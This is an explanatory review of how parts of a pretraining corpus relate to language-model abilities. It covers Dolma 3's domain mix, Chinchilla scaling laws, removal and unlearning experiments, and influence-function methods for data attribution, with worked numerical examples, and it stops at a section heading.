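# Which Parts of a Pretraining Corpus Support Which Abilities in Language Models, and Whether Knowing This Improves Scaling Laws

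## Training corpora, abilities and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the text in a very large collection of writing, called the pretraining corpus. Web pages usually make up most of the corpus, and the rest is program code, scientific papers, mathematics, encyclopedia articles and sometimes books or transcripts of conversation. The resulting models can solve arithmetic word problems, guess how someone will react to an insult and write short programs, although most of their training consists of predicting text. Researchers study the mix of sources to find out where such abilities come from, and to predict how a planned model will perform before anyone pays to train it.

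### Tokens, loss and bits per byte

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) counted 0.29335 tokens per byte using OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer on their corpus, so an average token covers about three and a half characters of English.

At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average over many tokens is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy. An optimisation algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that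 make up the network, would affect the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model learns arithmetic at this stage only because arithmetic helps to predict some of the text. This is the basic reason to expect the corpus to matter for abilities, but it also makes the link hard to trace, since one skill may help to predict many kinds of text.

Tokenizers differ, and a loss per token means little when the tokens differ in length. Researchers therefore convert it:

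bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token on the Pile is 2.885 bits per token. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte of that text, so the loss is about 0.85 bits per byte. As *Parameter Golf* (2026) explains, this is the number of bits a compression program would need for each byte if it encoded the text with the model's probabilities, so lower is better.

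Bits per byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, although many papers describe it that way. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing and should score the same, but on English web text, those with vocabularies of around 24,000 tokens scored best. This flaw matters for comparisons between tokenizers. It cannot change the ranking of models that share one tokenizer and one test text, because the ratio of tokens to bytes is the same for all of them.

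### What one open corpus contains

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on a corpus called Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists six sources for the corpus. Researchers call each source a domain.

| Domain | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl, a public archive of the web) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
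| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics (FineMath 3+) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The two columns of token counts differ because the developers chose how much of each source to use. They used just over half of the web text they had, and repeated the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times. They chose the proportions by training many small models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and comparing their scores. They also sorted the web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and gave science, mathematics, technology and software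 a much larger share than these topics have on the web. Wikipedia supplies about one token in 2,400.

A domain is named for the source of its text, which is only a rough guide to what the text is about. The FineMath pages are part of Common Crawl, and the academic PDFs contain plenty of equations, so training a model without the "mathematics" domain removes only some of the mathematics. Dolma 3 has no separate domains for books, film subtitles or chat logs. The Pile, an older corpus built from 22 named sources, had all three, and books from one collection made up 12 per cent of its bytes. A study of what novels or dialogue contribute would therefore have to pick them out of Dolma 3's web pages or use another corpus.

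### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. Olmo 3 spent over 90 per cent of its computing budget on it.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Olmo 3's set had 100 billion tokens. About a fifth was mathematics, nearly all of it written by other language models, and another fifth was code. Questions with answers made up 14 per cent, worked chains of reasoning 8 per cent, and instructions with responses 6 per cent. The remaining third was good web pages and PDFs. Some of this material is closely related to the tests that researchers later use. For example, the developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with the MATH benchmark, but they also searched the mid-training data for copies of benchmark questions and deleted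 any they found. A short final stage on long documents then trained the model to handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

Post-training turns the pretrained model, called the base model, into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers first trained it on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a program's check or that a judge rates well. Any of these stages may contribute to an ability seen in the finished assistant, so studies of the pretraining corpus usually test base models.

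### How researchers measure abilities

Eight benchmarks recur in the literature on training data.

| Benchmark | Usual label | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Common sense | Choose one of three answers about people's motives, feelings or likely next actions | 33% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | Choose the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene | 25% |
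| PIQA | Common sense | Choose the better of two ways to reach a practical goal | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning | Answer multiple-choice school science questions on which simple word-matching methods fail | about 25% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Solve school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | near 0 |
| MATH | Reasoning | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | near 0 |
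| MMLU | Knowledge | Answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from history to law | 25% |
| HumanEval | Code | Write a short Python function that passes automatic tests | near 0 |

The ability labels given to benchmarks are conventions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it. For example, papers often classify the harder part of ARC as a reasoning test. But when Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they rank 70 existing models, with some manual adjustment to keep formats together, ARC was grouped with medical and science exams and not with GSM8K. A data change that raises ARC scores may therefore have taught the model facts rather than improved its reasoning.

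A model's measured ability also depends on how the test is scored. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can show the model the options and have it pick a letter, or show it only the question and check which answer text it gives the highest probability. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's example, a school question about what keeps mould spores out of the lungs, the right answer is the letter B under the first method and the words "breathing mask" under the second. A small model may give the right words a fairly high probability and still be unable to match answers to letters.

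Small models score near chance on many of these tests, so accuracy on them cannot distinguish a good corpus from a bad one. The Olmo 3 team instead measured how well models predict the correct answer, in bits per byte. This measure keeps improving while accuracy stays flat. Much of the evidence about mixtures consists of such measurements. They are useful, but a model that predicts the correct answer better may still choose a wrong one.

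### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It carries the name of Chinchilla, the larger model they then built on its advice:

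L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

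Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit gives B = 2085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, increasing the training data from 100 billion tokens to 1 trillion cuts the data term by 57 per cent, from 0.197 to 0.085 nats. Another tenfold increase, to 10 trillion, again cuts it by 57 per cent, but that is now less than 0.05 nats. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first increase lowers the total loss only from about 2.20 to 2.08, because E (1.82) and the size term (0.18) do not change. With the original constants, each tenfold increase would cut the data term by 48 per cent.

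Developers concluded from the formula that they should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens per parameter. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, used nearly 850.

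### What the token count leaves out

D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a token from a recipe adds as much to it as a token from a proof. When a law is fitted to runs on one mixture, its constants reflect that mixture, and the law can't predict what would happen with another. Even E depends on the text, since a corpus of computer code is easier to predict than a corpus of poems.

Olmo 3's mid-training added less than 2 per cent to D, the number of training tokens, which by the formula should lower the loss by under a thousandth of a nat. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The comparison is imperfect, because the formula predicts loss rather than test scores, and because developers also reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of training,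 which tends to raise scores whatever the text. Ettinger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two mid-training runs with the same D and learning-rate schedule. Both used 100 billion tokens, but the first mix was weighted towards web text and questions with answers, and the second towards mathematics, code and chains of reasoning. The mathematics average was 27.5 after the first run and 60.8 after the second. On multiple-choice questions outside science, scores were higher after the first run, at 78.1 against 69.6.

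Corpus composition may also affect the scale at which an ability first appears. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or an effect of the scoring, but in either case the scale at which they occur can change. Among the models they surveyed, Wei and colleagues found that those with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU. Olmo 3, with 7 billion, scores between 60 and 75 per cent on the benchmark's four subject groups. It was trained on about twenty times as many tokens as GPT-3, one of the surveyed models, and on a different mixture, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each difference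 contributed.

Two questions follow: which data supports which ability, and whether data composition belongs in the scaling formula with N and D. Matlin and colleagues call the study of the first question "capability provenance." Adding composition to the formula would involve a separate loss for each domain, which depends on model size, token count and the share of every domain in the mixture (Dai and Zheng, 2026, *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*). Neither question is new. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists understanding scaling laws and identifying which aspects of training produce reasoning among many unsolved problems.

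The developers of the strongest models do not disclose their training corpora, so outsiders cannot study either question on those models. Most companies that release model weights also withhold the training data. The evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers train for the purpose, and from the few larger projects, such as Olmo 3 and the Pile, whose developers published the text.

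## What it means to say that a part of the corpus supports an ability

Saying that code supports reasoning could mean that a model trained without code would reason worse, that giving code slightly more weight would make the model reason better, or that some other mixture with more code would work better than the current one. Each is a prediction about a different training run, so one can be right while another is wrong.

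### Removing, reweighting and replacing data

Matlin and colleagues write each prediction as a formula, where θ is the trained model's parameters and f(θ) is what researchers measure, such as a benchmark score.

| Question | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| What if the model trains without the data z? | f(θ₋z) − f(θ) | θ₋z: parameters after training without z |
| What if z counts slightly more? | ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0 | θ_ε: parameters after training with weight 1 + ε on z |
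| What if the mixture changes? | f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w) | w and w′: the old and new shares of all domains |

Chance affects every training run, for example through the order of the documents, so the removal effect is properly an average over several runs.

The reweighting formula gives a slope, the rate at which the score starts to change as the weight of z moves away from its present value. Removal reduces that weight to zero, so the slope predicts its effect only if the score changes linearly over that range, but returns on training data usually diminish. Suppose a score equals 20 + 40(1 − e^(−5v)), where v is the weight of a domain and its present value is 1. The score is now 59.7 and the slope is 1.3 points per unit of weight. Extrapolating the slope predicts that removal would lower the score by 1.3 points, but it would lower it by 39.7. The model depends heavily on this domain, even though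 adding more of it would barely raise the score.

An experiment on fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, suggests that such gaps also occur in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. It used influence scores, which estimate the reweighting slope, to pick the 2.5 per cent of training examples that should most strengthen or most weaken this habit. Doubling the weight of these examples, or deleting them, had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses while keeping the same instructions strengthened or weakened the habit as intended. Doubling a weight is a much larger change than the tiny one the scores describe, so the mismatch does not prove the scores wrong, but it does mean that a developer can't tell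 from a list of influential examples what to do with them.

### A fixed budget turns removal into substitution

If developers delete a domain and change nothing else, the model trains on less text, and its score may fall for that reason alone. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) tested this kind of removal with a small model and eight datasets of unequal size. The large datasets looked more influential because leaving them out shortened training the most. The paper therefore defines removal at an equal number of training steps, with text from the other datasets replacing what was removed.

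Removing a domain while keeping the total number of tokens fixed is the right comparison for anyone with a fixed computing budget, but it replaces one mixture with another. If the removed domain had share w_k and the other domains fill the gap in proportion to their shares, each remaining share w_j becomes w_j/(1 − w_k). If Olmo 3's mix lost its code, 6.9 per cent of the tokens, and kept the same total, the share of web pages would rise from 76.1 to 81.7 per cent, or by roughly 330 billion tokens. Any change in a score would combine the effect of losing code with the effect of adding web pages and other filler, and a single pair of runs can't separate the two. If mathematics filled the gap instead, the apparent effect of code on GSM8K might shrink or even change sign.

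Matlin and colleagues therefore treat the replacement data and the training budget as part of the claim. For example, the claim that removing code lowers a score by three points is incomplete without a description of what replaced the code and how long the model trained.

### Redundant and complementary domains

Removing one domain at a time can also mislead when domains overlap or depend on each other. Here are two invented cases, each with two domains, A and B.

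| Training data | Score if A and B are redundant | Score if A and B are complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 60 | 60 |
| Only B | 60 | 20 |
| Only A | 60 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |

If domains A and B are redundant, perhaps because textbooks and homework forums teach the same arithmetic, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. A researcher who tried only single removals would conclude that neither domain matters. If the domains are complementary, removing either one lowers the score by 40 points. The two effects add up to 80 points, twice the 40-point gain from having both domains.

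One way to divide credit between the two domains is the Shapley value, which averages each domain's effect over both orders of adding them. This gives A and B 20 points each, which sums correctly to 40. But the result is the same whether the domains are redundant or complementary, and a developer can safely drop one domain only if they are redundant. Dropping one of two complementary domains would be a serious mistake. Only the full table distinguishes the two cases. It takes four training runs for two domains and would take 64 for the six sources of Dolma 3. Researchers who can't do that many runs fit interaction terms to a smaller number.

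Real corpora probably contain both complementarity and redundancy. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, argue that mathematics depends on a connected body of concepts, spread over many documents, which could collapse if one component were missing. This would make those documents complementary. The evidence for redundancy is more direct, though it again comes from fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained the mid-trained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 assistant-style examples and tried to find which examples produced habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. For most habits this worked no better than removing examples at random, and training on coding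 problems alone also brought out most of them. The clearest exception was refusing harmful requests. Their best guess is that the model had already picked up most of the habits during mid-training and that almost any assistant-style text elicits them. If so, the redundant source was in an earlier stage of training, and filtering the later data could not remove it.

### Five types of claim

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five claims that people make about training data, each with its own standard of evidence.

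| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence fails to establish |
|---|---|---|
| This data contributed to the behaviour | An attribution estimate for a stated target and a stated counterfactual | That the data will be useful in a later training decision |
| This property of the data explains the contribution | Inspection of content, wording and structure, and of rival explanations | That the model really depends on that property |
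| The relationship predicts new outcomes | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | That a forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| This change to the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures other abilities | That the reason for trying the change was correct, or that it works elsewhere |
| The data shapes the model's computation in this way | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data policy is best |

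The claims need not be settled in this order. A developer can find that a change works without knowing why.

Matlin and colleagues apply the list to an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, in a model with 160 million parameters. Coalson's team ranked web documents by their estimated influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10 per cent reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The ranking was a poor guide to which text contributed to toxicity because whole documents were too coarse a unit. A document could score highly because of toxic passages, but also because of common function words or odd tokens in harmless text. The team then suppressed about 2 per cent of individual tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in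 models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that suppressing those tokens helps. However, all these models trained on the same slice of web text, so nobody knows yet whether the rule for choosing tokens would work on another corpus, or beat a toxicity classifier that takes little compute.

### Past contribution and future usefulness

Data that built an ability may have little more to add once the model has learned from it. Multiplication tables might help a model early in training and be useless later, while worked algebra problems might do nothing until the model can multiply. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of data conditionally:

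Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t)

Support here means the change in the measure f that results from a change a to the data, given the partly trained model θ_t, the current mixture w and the remaining training budget B_t. The budget matters because text becomes less useful with repetition. Matlin and colleagues cite runs on limited pools of web text in which carefully filtered text worked better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the model had trained on the filtered pool too many times.

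The documents that most influenced a finished model are therefore not necessarily the best ones for training its successor. Matlin and colleagues still think attribution can guide pretraining, if it reveals a property that helpful documents share and that developers can look for in new text. They propose a test in which selecting documents by such a property must beat simpler methods on a new corpus with the same total compute budget, including the compute used for attribution. Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

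### Abilities, benchmarks and scores near chance

Benchmarks are matched to abilities only by convention, so a change in a benchmark score does not necessarily mean that the ability has changed. Removing exam pages from a corpus might lower a model's MMLU score only because the model has had less practice with lettered options. Matlin and colleagues recommend checking any finding on tasks with a different format from the tests that produced it.

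Scores near chance make attribution difficult, as they do comparisons between corpora. On 1,000 four-option questions, guessing gives 25 per cent with a standard error of 1.4 points, so two models performing at chance will often differ by two points. If a small model is already at chance on a test, removing a domain can't reliably lower its score, however much a larger model would need that domain. Researchers can still use influence scores to compute which documents would make the correct answer more probable, but if the model can't solve the problem, those documents may simply resemble the answer in wording or length. Bits per byte on the correct answer can still change when accuracy is at chance, but it measures only how well the model predicts that answer.

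### Unlearning as a cheap substitute for removal

Retraining a large model for every domain is too expensive for most researchers, so some start from the finished model and try to make it forget. The basic method is gradient ascent, which shifts the parameters so as to raise the loss on the chosen text. Most versions also protect other text:

objective to minimise = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

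A larger α gives more protection. If a benchmark score falls after unlearning, the researchers take this as evidence that the forgotten text supported the ability. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) write in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that the unlearned model should ideally match one trained from the start on everything except the chosen text. Few studies check this, because doing so requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

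Isonuma and Titov compared the effects of unlearning a dataset with the effects of leaving it out of pretraining, using a model of 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets. They measured how well the model predicts toxic, biased and false statements. With datasets of equal size, the correlations between the two effects were 0.42 for toxic statements, 0.74 for biased ones and 0.31 for false ones. The effects of unlearning partly predicted the effects of removal, but unlearning was far from a replacement for removal, and the test did not cover reasoning.

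Zhao and colleagues used a more elaborate version on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its corpus is not public, so they took the text from an open imitation of it. Whenever unlearning made the model worse at predicting other text, they paused to retrain it on such text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the target documents as poorly as the original model predicted the same documents cut up and shuffled. Unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics pages raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, and only from 5.4 to 6.1 on history. Zhao and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of precision, since physics is closer to mathematics than history is, but it could equally come from damage that spreads to similar text. The stopping rule also looks too severe, because a model that had never seen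 a mathematics page would still have learned English grammar and should predict an intact page better than a shuffled one.

#### Forgotten behaviour can return

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model forget sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and then retrained it on four fifths of them. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to at least 88 per cent of the original level. The retraining facts gave no clue to the others, so most of the information must still have been in the model. Xu and colleagues found that training on unrelated text can also bring forgotten material back, though more slowly. Newer methods resist retraining better. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes one that alters only the parts of the network most involved in an ability, but sufficiently strong further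 training still restored some of that ability. By contrast, in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, models whose pretraining data lacked a specialist subject stayed behind on it even after extensive later training on that subject.

Forgetting may also be incomplete from the start. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) points out that a model that no longer recalls a fact can often infer it from related facts. If unlearning leaves a score unchanged, the data may have been irrelevant, or the model may still be able to infer the answer from what it retains.

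#### Nearby knowledge suffers

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested models that had unlearned harmful material and still did well on standard benchmarks. They wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten text. The models could answer these questions before unlearning, but afterwards they gave answers of the lowest quality, often gibberish, to 75.2 per cent of them. On unrelated topics the figure reached 98.7 per cent, but there the researchers had trained a second model to find failures, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Reasoning may be especially fragile. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, unlearning methods that change the parameters lowered reasoning scores on every test set, although none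 of the methods targeted reasoning.

Gradient ascent can overstate the effect of removing a domain when another domain teaches the same skill. A model may learn one skill from both domain A and domain B and store it once. Retraining without A would leave the skill intact, but gradient ascent on A could destroy it, and the researcher would record a large effect where removal has none. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to be too destructive, with a narrow and unstable range in between.

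#### What control groups can repair

A good control group removes some of these doubts. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made some copies of Olmo 3 forget documents with high influence scores for a benchmark, and others forget random documents from the same topic. Subtracting the second group's loss of accuracy from the first's cancels the harm that any unlearning run of that size would do, as well as the effect of the topic as a whole. A further control, with random documents from the entire corpus, shows how much the topic itself matters. Forgetting the high-influence documents did clear extra damage on only one of four benchmarks, SocialIQA.

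However, matching the number of documents does not ensure that unlearning them changes the model by the same amount. If the selected documents are longer or produce larger gradients, they will change the model more, and standard benchmarks may miss the additional damage. The test is also not fully independent of the influence scores. Isonuma and Titov show that common gradient-based scores approximate the effect of a single step of unlearning, so unlearning a high-scoring document should hurt the benchmark almost by definition. A positive result is useful confirmation that the approximation holds over many steps, but it is weaker evidence about how the model acquired the ability.

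Even with a control group, an unlearning experiment cannot show what would happen if other text replaced the forgotten domain, because the unlearned model never trained on that text. Nor can it estimate the effect of adding more of the domain. In their later position paper, Matlin and colleagues use unlearning only to screen candidates, and base the decision on runs that train a model on different data.

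## How influence is estimated without retraining the model

To measure how much a model depends on one document, researchers could train a second model without it. But a web corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, and each would need its own training run. An influence function replaces these runs with a calculation on the finished model. It uses derivatives to estimate the reweighting slope, the rate at which the loss on a chosen text would change if one document were given slightly more weight in training.

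### From one document to the loss on a query

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z of a model with parameters θ. Suppose that training on n documents has found the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give one document z a small extra weight ε:

θ_ε = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n removes z entirely. At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with one entry per parameter, must be zero:

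(1/n) Σ ∇L(z_i, θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

A change in ε upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move to restore it. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how far they move:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. The less curved the loss is, the further the parameters must move to restore the balance.

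The query z′ is the text whose loss the researchers want to explain, such as a question followed by its correct answer. Its loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

dL(z′, θ_ε)/dε = −∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Koh and Liang, who brought the method from statistics to deep learning in 2017, kept the minus sign, so a helpful document has a negative score because extra weight on it lowers the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reverse the sign:

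I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

All scores below follow this convention. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z helped. Dividing the score by n gives the estimated increase.

### An example with two parameters

In a simple example, a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and is trained on four documents, with half the squared error as its loss. The best fit is θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. For a query with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 3, the model predicts 2, so the query's loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, −1).

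| Document | x₁, x₂ | Target | Prediction | Gradient | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 3 | 2 | (−2, 0) | 1 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | −1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | (0, −1) | 2 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | −2 |

For this loss, the curvature for each parameter is the average of the squared inputs, which is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2 for θ₁ and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 for θ₂. The two parameters do not interact, so the score of A is (−1)(−2)/2 = 1 and the score of C is (−1)(−1)/0.5 = 2. Without the Hessian, the scores would be 2 and 1, and A would wrongly rank above C. C matters more because the training data constrains θ₂ less tightly, so removing one document moves it further.

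Retraining confirms the order, since the query's loss rises by 0.625 without A and by 1.5 without C. The formula predicts much smaller rises, of 0.25 and 0.5, because it extrapolates a slope, which is inaccurate for a change as large as deleting half the evidence about one parameter. If the corpus contained 50 copies of each document, removing one copy of C would raise the loss by 0.0102, close to the formula's prediction of 0.0100.

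### How three methods replace the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 10 quadrillion for a model with 100 million parameters. That is too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three substitutes. In their experiments, each method compresses the gradients with a random projection, which shortens them while roughly preserving their dot products. It then scales the gradients to equal length, because long documents have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the rankings. The resulting scores lie between −1 and 1 and can be used to rank documents, but they no longer estimate a change in loss.

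Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian, as if the loss were equally curved in all directions. It needs by far the least computation of these methods, but in the example above it would not show that C matters more than A. If the gradients were scaled to equal length, the two documents would get the same score.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. It gives less weight to directions in which many documents have large gradients. It also uses the gradients of the queries to keep features common to all of them, such as the wording of a question template, from dominating. The original version also divides each gradient by the optimiser's running estimate of its usual size, a step that Sindlinger and colleagues omit.

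K-FAC stays closer to the theory. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Fisher information, which cannot have negative curvature, and it ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, so the layer's part of the matrix factors into two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, so its part would have about a trillion entries, but the two factors have only about two million in total. EK-FAC also corrects the curvature along each main direction. In a small check, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked documents almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, so they used plain K-FAC for their main results.

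| Method | Substitute for the Hessian | Preparation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | None | None | One gradient per document |
| TrackStar | Products of compressed gradients, from documents and queries | One pass over the documents | Storing a compressed gradient for each document |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One pass | Fitting the factors and applying them to every gradient |
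| EK-FAC | The same, with corrected curvatures | Two passes | The same, plus the extra pass |

These methods need a lot of storage and computation at the scale of pretraining. TrackStar's index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes for the 365 million passages of C4, a filtered web corpus. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring 1 billion tokens with EK-FAC and a model of 1 billion parameters takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 860,000 processor-hours. Using a model of 160 million parameters and some shortcuts reduced the 145 hours to 7.5. Most studies score only a sample of the corpus.

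### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then. It also assumes a positive-definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. In neural networks, the loss is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. If the curvature for θ₂ in the example were −0.5, document C's score would change from 2 to −2, and if it were zero, the score would be undefined. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the curvature. But as Sindlinger and colleagues note, Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that with such remedies the score no longer estimates the effect of removing a document and retraining.

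Even a perfect estimate of that effect would be hard to interpret, because one document among millions may change the loss by less than the chance differences between training runs. A group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores, and Matlin and colleagues warn that this sum does not equal the effect of removing the group. In the example, C and D have scores of 2 and −2, which sum to zero, but removing both documents would leave the model with nothing from which to learn θ₂.

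### Following the training path

Some methods avoid the need for a minimum by following the model through training. TracIn adds up a contribution from each step at which the model trained on z:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_t ∇L(z′, θ_t)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here θ_t is the state of the model at step t, and η_t is the learning rate. Each term estimates how much that one step lowered the loss on the query. TracIn doesn't account for how later training changes this gain. SGD-influence does, by multiplying the document's gradient by (I − η_t H_t) for every later step, where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian on that step's batch of text. SOURCE and MAGIC also trace a change through the later steps. They could give better estimates of the effect of removing a document, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they are hard to scale to many queries.

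Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of SGD-influence by retraining models with a document left out of a single update. One of the two main causes they found is that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and scales each parameter's update separately. Adapting the formula to AdamW raised its rank correlation with the retraining results from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions.

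Most of the remaining error came from treating every step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Scores were nearly perfect for text from the last few steps and much worse for text from early in training. Pretraining runs are long and use high learning rates for much of their length, so these methods are probably least accurate for the early stages, when a model acquires its basic abilities. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to select training examples, looking a few steps ahead worked at least as well as using scores from a complete earlier run. For a small image classifier, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at their highest learning rate and 25 at their lowest.

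Datamodels avoid gradients but require training many models on different subsets of the data. Researchers then fit a formula that predicts a model's result from the documents in its subset. Chang and colleagues credit this family of methods with some of the best results, but rule it out for pretraining large models, which is expensive to do even once.

### A test with known answers

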